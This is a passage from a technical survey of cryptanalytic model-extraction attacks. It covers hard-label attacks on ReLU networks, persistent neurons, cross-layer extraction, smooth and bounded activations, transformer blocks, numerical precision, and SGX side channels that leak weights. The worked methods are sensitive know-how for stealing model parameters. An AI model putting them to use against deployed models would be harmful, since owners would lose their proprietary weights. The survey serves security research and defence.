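*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* gave the first attack of this kind, for networks with a single output. It recovers the network's linear behaviour in enough activation patterns to work out all the weights. For *n* neurons in *k* hidden layers, the attack takes about *n* · 2^(*n*² + *n* + *k*) steps by the paper's estimate. That is about 17 million steps for four neurons in two layers and 5 · 10³⁴ for ten.

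The largest targets had about 100,000 parameters, and the attack took several hours on one processor core. According to Carlini and colleagues, though, none had more than four neurons, so nearly all of those parameters must have been weights on very many inputs. They describe the attack as using a polynomial number of queries, at least for some weights and architectures. The paper's own general estimate is less favourable because it contains a factor of 2^*n*.

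The 2024 attack by Carlini and colleagues works on networks with several classes and replaces the exponential search for signs. From a dual point, the attacker follows the boundary in both directions. On the neuron's active side, changes in its output reach later layers, so a later neuron tends to switch sooner there. The attacker takes a vote over many dual points to decide which side is active. Carlini and colleagues claim that the number of queries and the computing time both grow only polynomially with the size of the network.

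They report extracting 935,370 parameters from an image classifier with 832 neurons in four hidden layers. But this was a proof of concept that used access to the network's internals. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* also notes that the proof of concept excluded the time needed to determine which dual points belong to the same neuron.

Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their attack can't find the weights of a neuron that doesn't affect the decision boundary. They consider such neurons unlikely in normally trained networks.

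### Neurons that almost never switch

Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, dispute the polynomial claim. In their reading, it assumes that all neurons are about equally likely to be active or inactive, so that the attacker soon finds dual points for each of them. They define two kinds of neuron for which this fails. For inputs drawn from a given distribution, a neuron is

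- ε-persistent if it is inactive with probability at most ε, and
- ε-dead if it is active with probability at most ε.

With *N* queries and an ε below 1/*N*, the attacker will probably never see the neuron switch.

The weights alone can make a neuron persistent. Suppose a neuron receives *h*₁ and *h*₂ from a ReLU layer and computes *h*₁ + 2*h*₂ + 1. Only negative hidden values could switch it off, and the ReLU layer cannot output those, so no number of queries will produce a dual point for it. If all three signs are reversed, the neuron is dead. Biases can have nearly the same effect. A neuron that computes *h*₁ − *h*₂ + 5 switches off only when *h*₂ exceeds *h*₁ by at least 5, which may almost never happen.

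Depth makes such neurons more common because ReLU layers make the hidden activations for different inputs more alike. In a wide, randomly initialised ReLU network without biases, let *c* be the cosine of the angle between two inputs' activation vectors at one layer. At the next layer, it is about

$$\frac{\sqrt{1-c^2} + c\,(\pi - \arccos c)}{\pi} .$$

Two inputs at right angles have a cosine similarity of 0. This similarity rises to 0.32 after one layer, 0.74 after five, 0.87 after ten and 0.95 after twenty, where the two vectors are about 18° apart. A neuron that is active on one input is then likely to be active on the other.

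For example, suppose a neuron has no bias and 100 inputs with an average activation of 1. If 65 of its weights are +0.1 and the other 35 are −0.1, its average pre-activation is 3. If the neuron's inputs vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the pre-activation also has a standard deviation of 1, and the neuron is inactive for about one in 740 inputs to the network. If their standard deviation is 0.5, it is inactive for about one in a billion.

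Ito and colleagues measured the effect in networks with 20 layers of 256 neurons, trained on MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST clothing images. For each layer, they recorded the lowest probability of any neuron being active and the lowest probability of any neuron being inactive. Both fell roughly exponentially with depth. In the deeper layers, some neurons never switched on the random inputs sampled.

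They also collected a million dual points and counted how many belonged to each neuron. The count was roughly proportional to 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the neuron is active. This is the probability that two random inputs put the neuron in different states. It determines how long the attacker must wait:

| Neuron is inactive on | 2*p*(1 − *p*) | Search needed, compared with a balanced neuron |
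|---|---|---|
| 1 input in 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 input in 100 | 0.02 | 25 times |
| 1 input in 10,000 | 0.0002 | 2,500 times |
| 1 input in a billion | 0.000000002 | 250 million times |

If the rarest switches become exponentially rarer with depth, the number of queries needed to see them grows exponentially too. Ito and colleagues conclude that the attack isn't always polynomial. Their evidence for the exponential trend comes from experiments on plain, fully connected networks whose biases all started at zero. They don't prove that every deep network behaves this way.

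Other researchers have found far fewer persistent neurons. Canales-Martínez and colleagues reported none in the network they studied, and Carlini and colleagues called them rare. The protection these neurons provide therefore depends heavily on the network.

### Why the attacker can't ignore a persistent neuron

An attacker who finds no dual points for a neuron can leave it out of the copy. This is harmless for a dead neuron, since it outputs zero. But a persistent neuron sends changing values to the next layer, so leaving it out distorts the measurements there.

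Suppose the attacker has recovered the layer that produces *h*₁ and *h*₂. The next layer contains an ordinary neuron Q and a persistent neuron P, which both feed a neuron C:

$$Q = \max(0,\, h_1 - h_2), \qquad P = \max(0,\, h_1 + 2h_2 + 1), \qquad C = \max(0,\; 3Q - P + 5).$$

C switches at three hidden values that the attacker has found:

| *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Q | P (unknown to the attacker) | 3Q − P + 5 |
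|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 17 | 0 |

If C depended only on Q, it would switch at a single value of Q, but here it switches at 0, 1 and 4. An attacker who ignores P can't find weights that fit all three points.

In a wide layer, the attacker can still get an approximate answer from the other neurons. Ito and colleagues tested this by hiding one persistent neuron in the ninth layer and recovering the tenth. They measured the error as one minus the cosine of the angle between the true and recovered weights. Using more dual points reduced the error at first, but the improvement levelled off. The error also fell as the layer width *d* increased, roughly in proportion to 1/*d*^1.12 in the digit networks and 1/*d*^1.51 in the clothing networks. Going from 16 to 256 neurons per layer would reduce it by a factor of about 22 to 66. But the attacker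 can't choose the width of the victim's network, and the remaining error carries over into every later layer.

The raw-output attacks have the same problem, because a neuron that never switches produces no kinks either.

### Folding the neuron into the next layer

Ito and colleagues get around the problem with a method they call cross-layer extraction. A ReLU that is always active does nothing, so P is simply *h*₁ + 2*h*₂ + 1. Substituting this into C's pre-activation gives

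$$3Q - (h_1 + 2h_2 + 1) + 5 \;=\; 3Q - h_1 - 2h_2 + 4 .$$

The attacker knows Q, *h*₁ and *h*₂ at each of the three points in the table. They look for numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *e* such that *aQ* + *bh*₁ + *ch*₂ + *e* = 0 at all three. The solution, up to a common factor, is (3, −1, −2, 4). The coefficients of *h*₁ and *h*₂ give P's signature, (1, 2), even though the attacker never saw P switch. P's sign and bias remain unknown because they have merged with C's parameters, but the copy doesn't need them as long as P stays active.

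The attacker needs points where Q is active and points where it is inactive. If Q were active at all of them, it would always equal *h*₁ − *h*₂, and the attacker couldn't distinguish its contribution from theirs. Pairs of dual points therefore aren't enough to tell reliably which points belong to the same neuron. In the experiments, three dual points were enough for layers of 128 or 256 neurons, and layers of 64 needed four. Searching all triples is slow because 20,000 dual points form about 1.3 trillion. Ito and colleagues suggest finding one convincing pair or triple and then adding points one at a time.

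If a layer has several persistent neurons, the attacker can recover only a weighted sum of their weights from each neuron in the next layer. By repeating the procedure on enough next-layer neurons, the attacker learns which combinations are possible and can build a working copy from any set of neurons that produces the same combinations. Here, the limit on hidden activations keeps the individual neurons' exact weights hidden but doesn't prevent the attacker from copying the network's behaviour.

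Ito and colleagues tested this step on digit networks with 1, 2 and 13 persistent neurons in the fourth layer. They found the correct number in each network, and the recovered combinations matched the true ones to within an angle of about 10⁻⁸. The test used the fifth layer's dual points and didn't include the errors that a complete attack would have accumulated by that stage.

### How often the copy is wrong

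The copy fails only if a neuron leaves the state the attacker assumed. If there are *n* ε-persistent and *m* ε-dead neurons, the probability that at least one of them does so on a random input is at most the sum of their individual probabilities. Therefore

$$\Pr[\text{copy is correct}] \;\ge\; 1 - (n+m)\,\varepsilon .$$

With 12 persistent and 8 dead neurons and an ε of 1 in 10,000, the copy is correct with probability at least 1 − 20 · 0.0001 = 99.8%. This bound holds even if the neurons don't switch independently. With 1,000 such neurons, the bound drops to 90%, and with 10,000 it drops to zero, although the copy might still be accurate.

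The bound assumes that the attacker has recovered the rest of the network exactly, and it applies only to the input distribution used to define ε. A neuron that almost never switches when the inputs are random noise may switch often when they are photographs. Because P's bias has merged with C's, the attacker can't calculate which inputs would switch P off and so doesn't know where the copy will fail.

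Rare failures can also be important. For example, if an attacker treats the output neuron of the clipped secret-string network as dead, the copy satisfies the bound but rejects the correct password.

### Faster grouping

*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, from August 2026, speeds up the step that groups dual points by neuron. The older method compares every pair of dual points with a slow matrix calculation. The new method uses the directions of the boundary on either side of each bend. As seen from the target layer, the difference between suitably scaled versions of these two directions is a multiple of the neuron's weights. Two bends caused by the same neuron therefore give parallel differences, and their four boundary directions span at most three dimensions instead of four. A second version estimates the weights from each bend separately and compares the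 estimates.

Grouping 2,000 dual points took about a minute, compared with an estimated 847 hours for the older method. Using only labels, the researchers recovered the signatures of the first two layers of a digit classifier with four hidden layers of 64 neurons each. They also recovered 26 of the 64 signatures in the third layer, where they limited the experiment so that they could compare methods.

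They recovered the first layer's signatures and 238 of the 256 in the second layer for the wider image classifier that Carlini and colleagues had used. They still needed access to the network's internals to find its dual points.

The paper also reports the first label-only attack on convolutional networks with max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small area of an image. It recovered the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image classifier, in under 13 hours. Because the neurons in a convolutional layer share their weights, the attack can combine bends from different neurons. Rare switches should also be less of a problem, because a neuron at the edge of an image that hardly ever switches may share its weights with one in the middle that switches often.

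None of this helps with a fully connected neuron that produces no dual points, since there is nothing to group.

### The first complete extractions

In September 2026, Ito, Miura and Todo reported what they believe to be the first complete label-only extractions of trained deep ReLU networks (*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*). Carlini and colleagues had already added a complete extraction to an updated version of their paper, but its target was an artificial network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons. They had built this network to satisfy the assumption in dispute, choosing orthogonal weights and setting the biases so that each neuron was active on about half the sampled inputs.

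The new attack finds signs without extra queries. When a neuron is active, its weights contribute to the direction of the decision boundary. Over many bends, the boundary's alignment with those weights therefore varies more on the active side than on the inactive one. In a digit network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, this test correctly identified 506 of 510 signs in the second to fifth layers, using 50 dual points per neuron. The older test identified 337 correctly with the same points, even though it had access to the network's internals.

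Ito and colleagues then attacked four networks with 16 neurons per hidden layer from start to finish:

| Training data | Hidden layers | Queries | Hidden neurons recovered | Same label as the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 4 | 5.3 billion | 64 of 64 | 98.5% |
| Digits | 6 | 106 billion | 93 of 96 | 99.9% |
| Clothing | 4 | 5.3 billion | 64 of 64 | 100.0% |
| Clothing | 6 | 106 billion | 95 of 96 | 99.7% |

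The unrecovered neurons were dead or active on at most 1% of random inputs. The last column shows agreement on 100,000 random-noise inputs, so agreement on real pictures could be higher or lower.

Collecting dual points took nearly all the queries, roughly 265,000 for each point. The networks with four hidden layers required almost 400,000 queries per weight, about nine times as many as Liu and colleagues needed for their narrow digit network with raw outputs.

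Ito and colleagues found no persistent neurons in the four networks, so these extractions don't show that the attack can handle such neurons. They say cross-layer extraction could recover them but haven't tested it as part of a complete attack.

They did adapt the technique to the kink-hidden weights that Liu and colleagues could not recover. These weights can still show up in the next layer's switches, where the new attack searches for them.

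### Numerical noise

Ito and colleagues (2025) call both their own attack and the one by Carlini and colleagues "entirely theoretical", because both assume that the attacker can measure every existing dual point exactly. They leave open whether the attacks would still work reliably with the rounding errors that build up in practice.

The 2026 extractions partly answer this question. They worked through six hidden layers of 16 neurons in ordinary computer arithmetic, and the recovered weights of each hidden neuron, scaled to length 1, were within 10⁻⁵ of the true ones. The copy with the lowest agreement, 98.5%, included every hidden neuron, so missing neurons can't explain its errors, and numerical error is the most likely cause.

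Networks with persistent neurons are probably harder to extract. To count these neurons, the attacker must tell which numbers in a calculation would be zero if the measurements were exact. That was easy in the noise-free tests, but after several imperfectly recovered layers, a number that should be zero may look like the small contribution of a real neuron. No one has reported a complete label-only extraction of a trained network with persistent neurons, or of one as deep as the 20-layer networks in which Ito and colleagues measured the exponential trend.

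## Attacks on networks with smooth or bounded activations

Since 2025, cryptanalysts have published attacks on most of the common alternatives to ReLU. Attacks on ReLU networks depend on a sharp change at the input where a neuron switches. Sigmoid, tanh and GELU change gradually, and sigmoid and tanh also confine every hidden value to a short interval. In 2023, Canales-Martínez and colleagues wrote that their attack on ReLU networks would extend to any activation function made of straight pieces, but not to smooth ones such as sigmoid, which made replacing ReLU look like an easy defence.

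### PReLU keeps the kink but has no silent side

The parametric ReLU (PReLU) leaves positive pre-activations unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a slope *s*, learned separately for each neuron. A PReLU neuron can output any real number, so its range doesn't limit the attacker. In *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) reported the first practical extraction of such networks, for slopes between 0 and 1.

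Suppose neuron A in the two-neuron network has a slope of *s* = 0.2. At its critical point (0.5, 0), the measurements that were 0.6 and 0.3 with a ReLU are now 0.48 and 0.24. Both are multiplied by 1 − *s* = 0.8, so their ratio still gives the signature (2, 1).

The old test for the sign fails because it requires a side on which the output doesn't react to A. Raising both inputs by 0.1, which leaves B unchanged, now raises the output by 0.9, and lowering both by the same amount reduces it by 0.18. The attacker can still identify the negative side, because a slope below 1 makes the change smaller there. The ratio 0.18 / 0.9 also gives the slope, 0.2.

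The neuron wiggle works poorly in this case. Chen and colleagues tried it on a digit network with two hidden layers of 210 neurons and slopes above 0.9, and it got 48 of the second layer's 210 signs wrong. Using thousands of critical points per neuron instead of 200 corrected none of these errors. Their own method made no mistakes. It treats each PReLU neuron as a pair, one passing on only positive values and the other only negative ones, and recovers the outgoing weights of both. The ratio of those weights is the slope. Calculating the slopes this way, instead of calculating each one separately, cut the copy's worst-case error from 0.55 to about 10⁻⁶ in a network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons.

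The largest digit network that Chen and colleagues extracted had 47,221 parameters in one hidden layer. Extracting it took about 4.5 million queries, or about 95 per parameter, compared with about 30 per parameter for the 100,000-parameter ReLU network that Carlini and colleagues extracted. The copy's output was never off by more than 1.5 · 10⁻⁹. The largest digit network they extracted with two hidden layers had only 4,421 parameters. When Chen and colleagues raised the number of inputs from 196 to 784, the step that sharpens the recovered weights often failed. This also happened in large ReLU networks, so PReLU is probably not the cause.

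Scores were nearly as useful as logits, because the logarithm of the ratio of two scores equals the difference between their logits. For one ten-class network, the attack took 24 million queries with all ten scores and 33 million with only the top two.

Width was a bigger obstacle. ReLU's limited range helps the attacker here, because inactive neurons roughly halve the number of unknown weights at each critical point. PReLU has no inactive neurons, so the attack fails if the layer feeding the target neuron is wider than the narrowest layer before it. In *Breaking Slope and Structure Restrictions* (2026), Ma, Chen and colleagues removed both this restriction and the one on slopes, using only labels. They worked out exactly how many linear constraints an expansive PReLU network places on its hidden values, and recovered the signatures despite them. They tested the attack on several hundred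 expansive networks.

### Curvature in place of kinks

In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations*, Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026) attack networks with smooth activations, including GELU, SiLU, SELU and sigmoid. (SiLU multiplies the pre-activation by its sigmoid, and SELU is a rescaled ELU.) They rely on these functions being almost linear outside a narrow region. *Smoothness Adaptivity in Constant-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) verifies that GELU and SiLU resemble ReLU away from zero, while sigmoid and a rescaled tanh resemble a step from 0 to 1.

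The approximation is very close. A bound in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* implies that at a pre-activation of −5, GELU's output lies within 1.5 millionths of zero. By symmetry, it is equally close to 5 at +5. Between the two straight parts, the function has to bend. According to *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026), GELU's second derivative, which measures this bending, is

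$$\mathrm{GELU}''(z) = \frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,(2 - z^2) .$$

It peaks at about 0.80 when *z* is 0, falls to about −0.11 at ±2, and then fades quickly.

The two-neuron network shows how curvature can replace the kink. Give both neurons GELU activations and query around the input (3, −5), where A's pre-activation is 0 and B's is 10. B is deep in its linear part, so practically all the curvature comes from A. In the direction Δ, the output's second derivative is therefore

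$$3 \cdot \mathrm{GELU}''(0) \cdot (w_A \cdot \Delta)^2 .$$

The attacker takes the same measurement as for a kink, but divides the result by the square of the step:

| Direction | Second derivative | Square root, relative to (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 9.57 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 2.39 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 21.54 | 3 |

The last column leads to the same signature as with the ReLU, (2, 1).

An attacker can also compare neighbouring linear zones. The output's slopes along the two inputs are −2 and 2 where A is far below zero and B is far above it, and 4 and 5 where both are far above zero. The difference, (6, 3), is A's signature multiplied by its outgoing weight. This method needs only first derivatives, which are easier to measure accurately, but the attacker must find two zones that differ in a single neuron.

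Asselineau and colleagues report that several activation functions make signatures easier to recover than ReLU does. One likely reason is that the attacker no longer has to find a query where a neuron's pre-activation is exactly zero. In the example, a query where A's pre-activation is 0.5 instead of 0 gives smaller second derivatives, but in the same ratios.

### Signs, sizes and unknown activation functions

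With GELU, as with ReLU, curvature does not reveal the sign of a neuron's incoming weights. Since GELU(−*z*) = GELU(*z*) − *z*, reversing all of those weights changes the neuron's output only by a linear function. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (Shi and Fu, 2026) credits Asselineau and colleagues with formalising this property as affine symmetry and analysing the resulting ambiguity. With sigmoid, reversing a neuron turns its output *h* into 1 − *h*. The copy can compensate exactly by reversing the outgoing weights and adjusting the next layer's biases, so either sign is correct and the attacker does not need to recover it.

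Smooth activations also reveal the size of the weights, which is hidden in a ReLU network because weights can be rescaled between layers without changing the output. GELU's bend has a fixed width when measured in the pre-activation, so if the bend is ten times narrower along a line through the input space, the weights along that line are ten times larger.

Asselineau and colleagues show that an attacker can identify the activation function from the shape of the bend, even if the owner keeps the function secret. As an input moves through a GELU neuron's transition, the second derivative has a central peak with a dip on either side. Each dip is 13.5% as deep as the peak is high, compared with 7.4% for SiLU, and these ratios don't depend on the weights. A sigmoid neuron's second derivative instead has one hump above zero and an equal one below.

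In deeper networks, sigmoid creates a difficulty that GELU does not. An active GELU neuron in its linear range passes on small changes in full, so the attacker can keep the early layers in that range and study a later neuron through them. A sigmoid neuron is flat at both ends and passes on almost no change there. The attacker must therefore reach the later neuron through early neurons in their curved range, then subtract the curvature those neurons add. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* that the attack by Asselineau and colleagues needs high numerical precision and may recover only some of the parameters. The need to subtract this curvature could be one source of these limits.

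### Clipped and stepped activations

Qi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks with Various Activation Functions*, sort activation functions into categories and design an attack for each. They cover Leaky ReLU (a PReLU whose slope is fixed in advance), HardTanh, ELU and the step function, with attacks using raw outputs and hard labels. They also extend PReLU extraction to hard labels.

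HardTanh clips values to between −1 and 1, so its outputs have the same bounds as tanh's. Clipping helps the attacker because it gives each neuron two kinks, at pre-activations of −1 and 1. If changing a single input by 0.5 moves the neuron from one kink to the other, the pre-activation has changed by 2, so the weight on that input has magnitude 2 / 0.5 = 4.

A step neuron outputs 0 or 1, so the next layer can receive only finitely many combinations of inputs. This hides that layer's weights very effectively. If A and B are step neurons, a step neuron that switches on when A + B exceeds 1.5 behaves the same as one that switches on when 3A + 2B exceeds 4, since both need A and B to be on. Nobody can tell from the outputs which one the network contains, but a copy behaves the same with either.

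The properties of the functions suggest the following comparison:

| Activation | Where a neuron shows itself | Is the wrong sign harmless? | Can outputs reveal the size of the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, PReLU | one kink | no | no |
| HardTanh | two kinks | yes | yes |
| Step | one jump | yes | no |
| GELU, SiLU | a bend | no | yes |
| Sigmoid, tanh | a bend between two flat parts | yes | yes |

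No activation function is the most resistant to extraction in every respect. Step functions reveal the least about the weights, but this doesn't help an owner who only wants to protect the network's behaviour. Signs and wide layers were harder to recover with PReLU than with ReLU until researchers adapted the attacks. Sigmoid makes signs trivial to recover but weakens the signals from deep layers. Shi and Fu note that the results of Qi and colleagues depend both on the activation function and on whether the attacker sees logits or labels.

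Qi and colleagues also discuss whether combining several activation functions in one network would make it more secure. The attacker would then have to identify the function for each neuron. But Asselineau and colleagues conclude that neither smoothness nor a secret activation function protects a network effectively, which suggests the added work would be manageable.

### Transformer blocks

GELU and SiLU matter mainly because transformers use them. In each transformer block, the feed-forward part expands its input vector into a wider hidden layer, then shrinks it again. Because the hidden layer is wide, many neurons may be in the curved part of their activation function for the same input, which makes it difficult to isolate a single one.

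Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, don't isolate neurons. They measure the Hessian, the table of second derivatives for every pair of inputs. For the two-neuron network with GELU activations, it is

$$3\,\mathrm{GELU}''(z_A)\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix} \;-\; 2\,\mathrm{GELU}''(z_B)\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each neuron contributes a fixed matrix, built from its own weights, to the Hessian, scaled by an amount that depends on the input and the output being measured. Given enough different Hessians, the attacker can solve for these matrices. A Hessian for a network with *d* inputs takes 2*d*² + 1 queries, and the same queries provide the Hessians for all outputs.

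They tested this on vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. They obtained 16 Hessians from 8,193 queries, and the recovered weight directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 with the true ones for GELU and 0.94 for SiLU. A cosine of 0.92 corresponds to an angle of about 23°, which is much less precise than the ReLU extractions. But after they used more queries to fit the block's other parameters and put the copy into the original classifier, its top answer stayed the same more than 92% of the time. Only one block was a copy, so this figure is weak evidence of how well a fully copied transformer would do.

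Many current language models use a gated version, in which each hidden neuron multiplies its SiLU or GELU output by a second weighted sum of the inputs. Shi and Fu recover such blocks by comparing the outputs for *x* and −*x*. Half the difference doesn't depend on the signs of the gate weights, so they can find the sizes of those weights first. Let *c* be the size of a neuron's gate weights and *C* the strength of the rest of its path to the output. They get *c*²*C* from small inputs and *cC* from very large ones. If the results are 45 and 15, then *c* is 3 and *C* is 5. They then get the signs from half the sum of the outputs.

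The very large inputs help the attacker because they saturate part of the SiLU function. In six layers of Qwen, an open-weight language model, the median error of the recovered blocks was between 4 · 10⁻⁸ and 9 · 10⁻⁶ in high-precision arithmetic.

In both studies, the attacker can send any vector straight into the block and read its output. Shi and Fu say that nobody has found a way to obtain those internal responses from a complete model's outputs.

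### Saturation

For a sigmoid neuron, a small change in the pre-activation *z* reaches the output multiplied by the slope

$$\sigma'(z) = \sigma(z)\,(1-\sigma(z)) \approx e^{-|z|} \quad\text{for large } |z| .$$

The slope is ¼ at zero, 0.0066 at 5, and about 2 · 10⁻⁹ at 20. In a deep network, these factors multiply. Suppose one neuron per layer carries the signal, all the weights between them are 1, and biases hold each neuron at the same pre-activation. The table gives the number of layers after which a signal that started at size 1 becomes too small to change an output of 1, for three standard computer formats:

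| Pre-activation | Slope | 64-bit | 32-bit | 16-bit (FP16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.105 | 17 layers | 8 layers | 4 layers |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 8 layers | 4 layers | 2 layers |
| 10 | 4.5 · 10⁻⁵ | 4 layers | 2 layers | 1 layer |
| 20 | 2.1 · 10⁻⁹ | 2 layers | 1 layer | 1 layer |

Large weights make this worse. If a neuron's weights and bias all become four times larger, a pre-activation of 5 becomes 20. The weights amplify the incoming signal four times, but the activation's slope falls by a factor of more than three million, so the resulting signal is about 800,000 times weaker.

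Rounding affects the two ends of the sigmoid differently. At an input of −20, the output is about 2 · 10⁻⁹, which a 32-bit number can hold accurately. At 20, the output should be 1 minus that amount, but 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. Rounding also removes the small value at the lower end when the next layer adds it to a much larger number.

Saturation does not stop an attacker who can move the neuron out of it. In the first layer, that usually means choosing an input that brings the pre-activation close to zero. Large weights make the transition easier to find, because the output jumps from one level to another within a short distance and a binary search can locate the jump. In deeper layers, there may be no input that brings the neuron out of saturation. For example, if a sigmoid neuron has a bias of 30 and the absolute values of its weights on the previous sigmoid layer add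 up to 10, its pre-activation never drops below 20 and its output is always within about 2 · 10⁻⁹ of 1. The attacker will probably never learn its weights, but can replace the neuron with the constant 1, and the copy will hardly differ from the original unless later weights are enormous.

### Weights that more digits would reveal

Some weights in a ReLU network stay hidden even from an attacker with exact outputs and unlimited queries. Replacing ReLU with a smooth function can expose such a weight to an attacker who gets enough digits of the output. In the earlier one-input network with neurons A, B and C, no query could reveal the positive weight *w* between A and C, because A and C were never active together. With GELU in all three neurons, no neuron is ever completely inactive. At *x* = 2, neuron C outputs about −0.146 if *w* is 0.1 and about −0.056 if *w* is 1, so the weight now affects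 what the network does and queries can reveal it. Fefferman's uniqueness theorem gives a general result for tanh networks, showing that exact outputs determine almost all possible sets of weights.

Smooth networks demand more digits in return. With a ReLU, the measured effect of a kink grows in proportion to the step. With a smooth function, the effect of the bend grows with the square of the step, so small steps produce very faint signals. Large steps don't solve the problem, because the curvature changes along the way. For the measurement at (3, −5) in the direction (1, 0), the largest possible errors are as follows, assuming that only the final output is rounded:

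| Output format | GELU, best step | GELU, error | ReLU, error with a step of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 0.0002 | 4 · 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 32-bit | 0.03 | 0.1% | 6 · 10⁻⁷ |
| 16-bit (FP16) | 0.26 | 9% | 0.5% |

The ReLU column assumes that the attacker has located the critical point exactly. Real networks also round at every layer.

Shi and Fu found a similar loss when they ran gated blocks in four lower-precision formats, including two 16-bit ones. The median error rose to between 0.3% and 4.6%, and no run recovered every stored weight. Low precision therefore protected the exact weights, but an attacker who only wants a working copy may accept an error of a few per cent. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) argues that the existing polynomial-time attacks on ReLU networks don't apply to its own 16-bit convolutional models, because those attacks rely on high precision, typically 64-bit, and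 on small or simple networks. Shi and Fu's results suggest that low precision alone doesn't prevent an approximate copy, at least of a block that the attacker can query directly.

An attacker can also adapt to less precise outputs. Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja found in *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction* that rounding outputs to multiples of 2⁻³¹ (about 5 · 10⁻¹⁰) completely broke the original attack by Carlini and colleagues, which uses very small steps. Hasan and Vassilev found that rounding and random noise also greatly weakened their attack on smooth blocks when the step size was fixed. After they adjusted the step size, the average cosine similarity returned to 0.92 with rounding and 0.91 with noise.

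Low-precision arithmetic can even create new kinks. Zhang and colleagues study systems that compute on private data using fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point and wrap around when they get too large. In a format that runs from −128 to just under 128, a value that should reach 128 becomes −128. The output then jumps even if the activation function is smooth, and the attacker can use the jump to find exactly where an internal value crossed a known limit. Zhang and colleagues used these jumps to recover all the parameters of expansive networks with smooth, unbounded activations, at much lower precision than earlier attacks needed.

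## Attacks that observe the computation through a side channel

The overflow jumps in fixed-point arithmetic help an attacker because they show when a hidden value has crossed a known limit. A side channel can reveal similar crossings in an ordinary floating-point network, and the attacker may not need the network's output.

A side channel can reveal the state of each neuron separately in every run, so the attacker no longer has to study a deep neuron through the layers after it or work out which neuron caused a given kink. But the side channel can only reveal values that occur. If the leak changes when a neuron's pre-activation crosses a threshold, the attacker needs inputs that put the pre-activation on both sides of that threshold, and for a deep neuron the earlier layers determine whether such inputs exist.

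### Why the exponential function leaks

An enclave lets a company run a secret model on a computer that someone else administers. SGX, the Intel technology that Spielman and colleagues attacked, encrypts the enclave's memory but doesn't guarantee protection against side channels. Intel leaves it to programmers to write code whose memory accesses don't depend on secrets. The administrator controls the operating system and can count the instructions that the enclave executes in each block of memory. The study assumes that the attacker is this administrator, who knows the program and the network's architecture and chooses the inputs, but can't read the weights.

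The counts would be useless if every neuron executed the same number of instructions. Sigmoid, tanh, softplus and ELU all use the exponential function, which contains shortcuts for speed. A standard way to compute it is to write $e^x = 2^k e^r$, where *k* is a whole number and *r* lies between −0.347 and 0.347 (half the natural logarithm of 2). A short formula gives $e^r$, and multiplying by a power of two is easy for a computer. How much of this work the program has to do depends on *x*:

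| Input *x* | What the function does |
|---|---|
| above 88.72 | returns infinity, because the result is too large for a 32-bit number |
| size above 1.04, but not extreme | calculates *k* |
| size between 0.347 and 1.04 | adds or subtracts ln 2 once, because *k* must be −1 or 1 |
| size between 4 · 10⁻⁹ and 0.347 | skips the splitting step |
| size below 4 · 10⁻⁹ | returns 1 + *x* |
| below −103.97 | returns zero, because the result is too small |

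Spielman and colleagues make a few further distinctions and count 11 cases in the version supplied with SGX. The attacker can tell from the instruction count which case applied, and so which range *x* was in.

### From thresholds to weights

Suppose neuron A from the two-neuron network uses the exponential function as its activation. Its pre-activation is 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1, but the attacker doesn't know these numbers. With *x*₂ at 0, a binary search finds that the instruction count changes at *x*₁ = 44.86084. The pre-activation there must be 88.72168, the exact upper threshold. With *x*₁ at 0, the same change happens at *x*₂ = 89.72168. A third search, with *x*₂ at 0 again, finds the lower threshold at *x*₁ = −51.486. This gives three linear equations:

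$$44.86084\,w_1 + b = 88.72168, \qquad 89.72168\,w_2 + b = 88.72168, \qquad -51.486\,w_1 + b = -103.972 .$$

Subtracting the third from the first gives *w*₁ = 2. The bias is then −1, and the second equation gives *w*₂ = 1.

The attacker has to use at least two different thresholds. If all three points lay on the upper threshold, a neuron with zero weights and a bias of 88.72168 would fit the equations just as well. A single threshold gives only the neuron's signature, as the kink of a ReLU does, while adding a second also reveals the scale of the weights.

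Spielman and colleagues tested this on a network that predicts insurance costs. It has 11 inputs and a first layer of 100 exponential neurons, followed by two small ReLU layers. The first layer has 1,100 weights and 100 biases, and the attack recovered all 1,200. Each neuron has 12 unknowns, so it needs 12 equations. With 20 search steps per equation, the attack runs the network 12 · 100 · 20 = 24,000 times, plus a short calibration.

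| Search steps per equation | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8 | 786 |
| 20 | 0.008 | 4.5 |
| 25 | 0.0005 | 0.26 |
| 30 | 0.0004 | 0.15 |
| 55 | 0.0004 | 0.15 |

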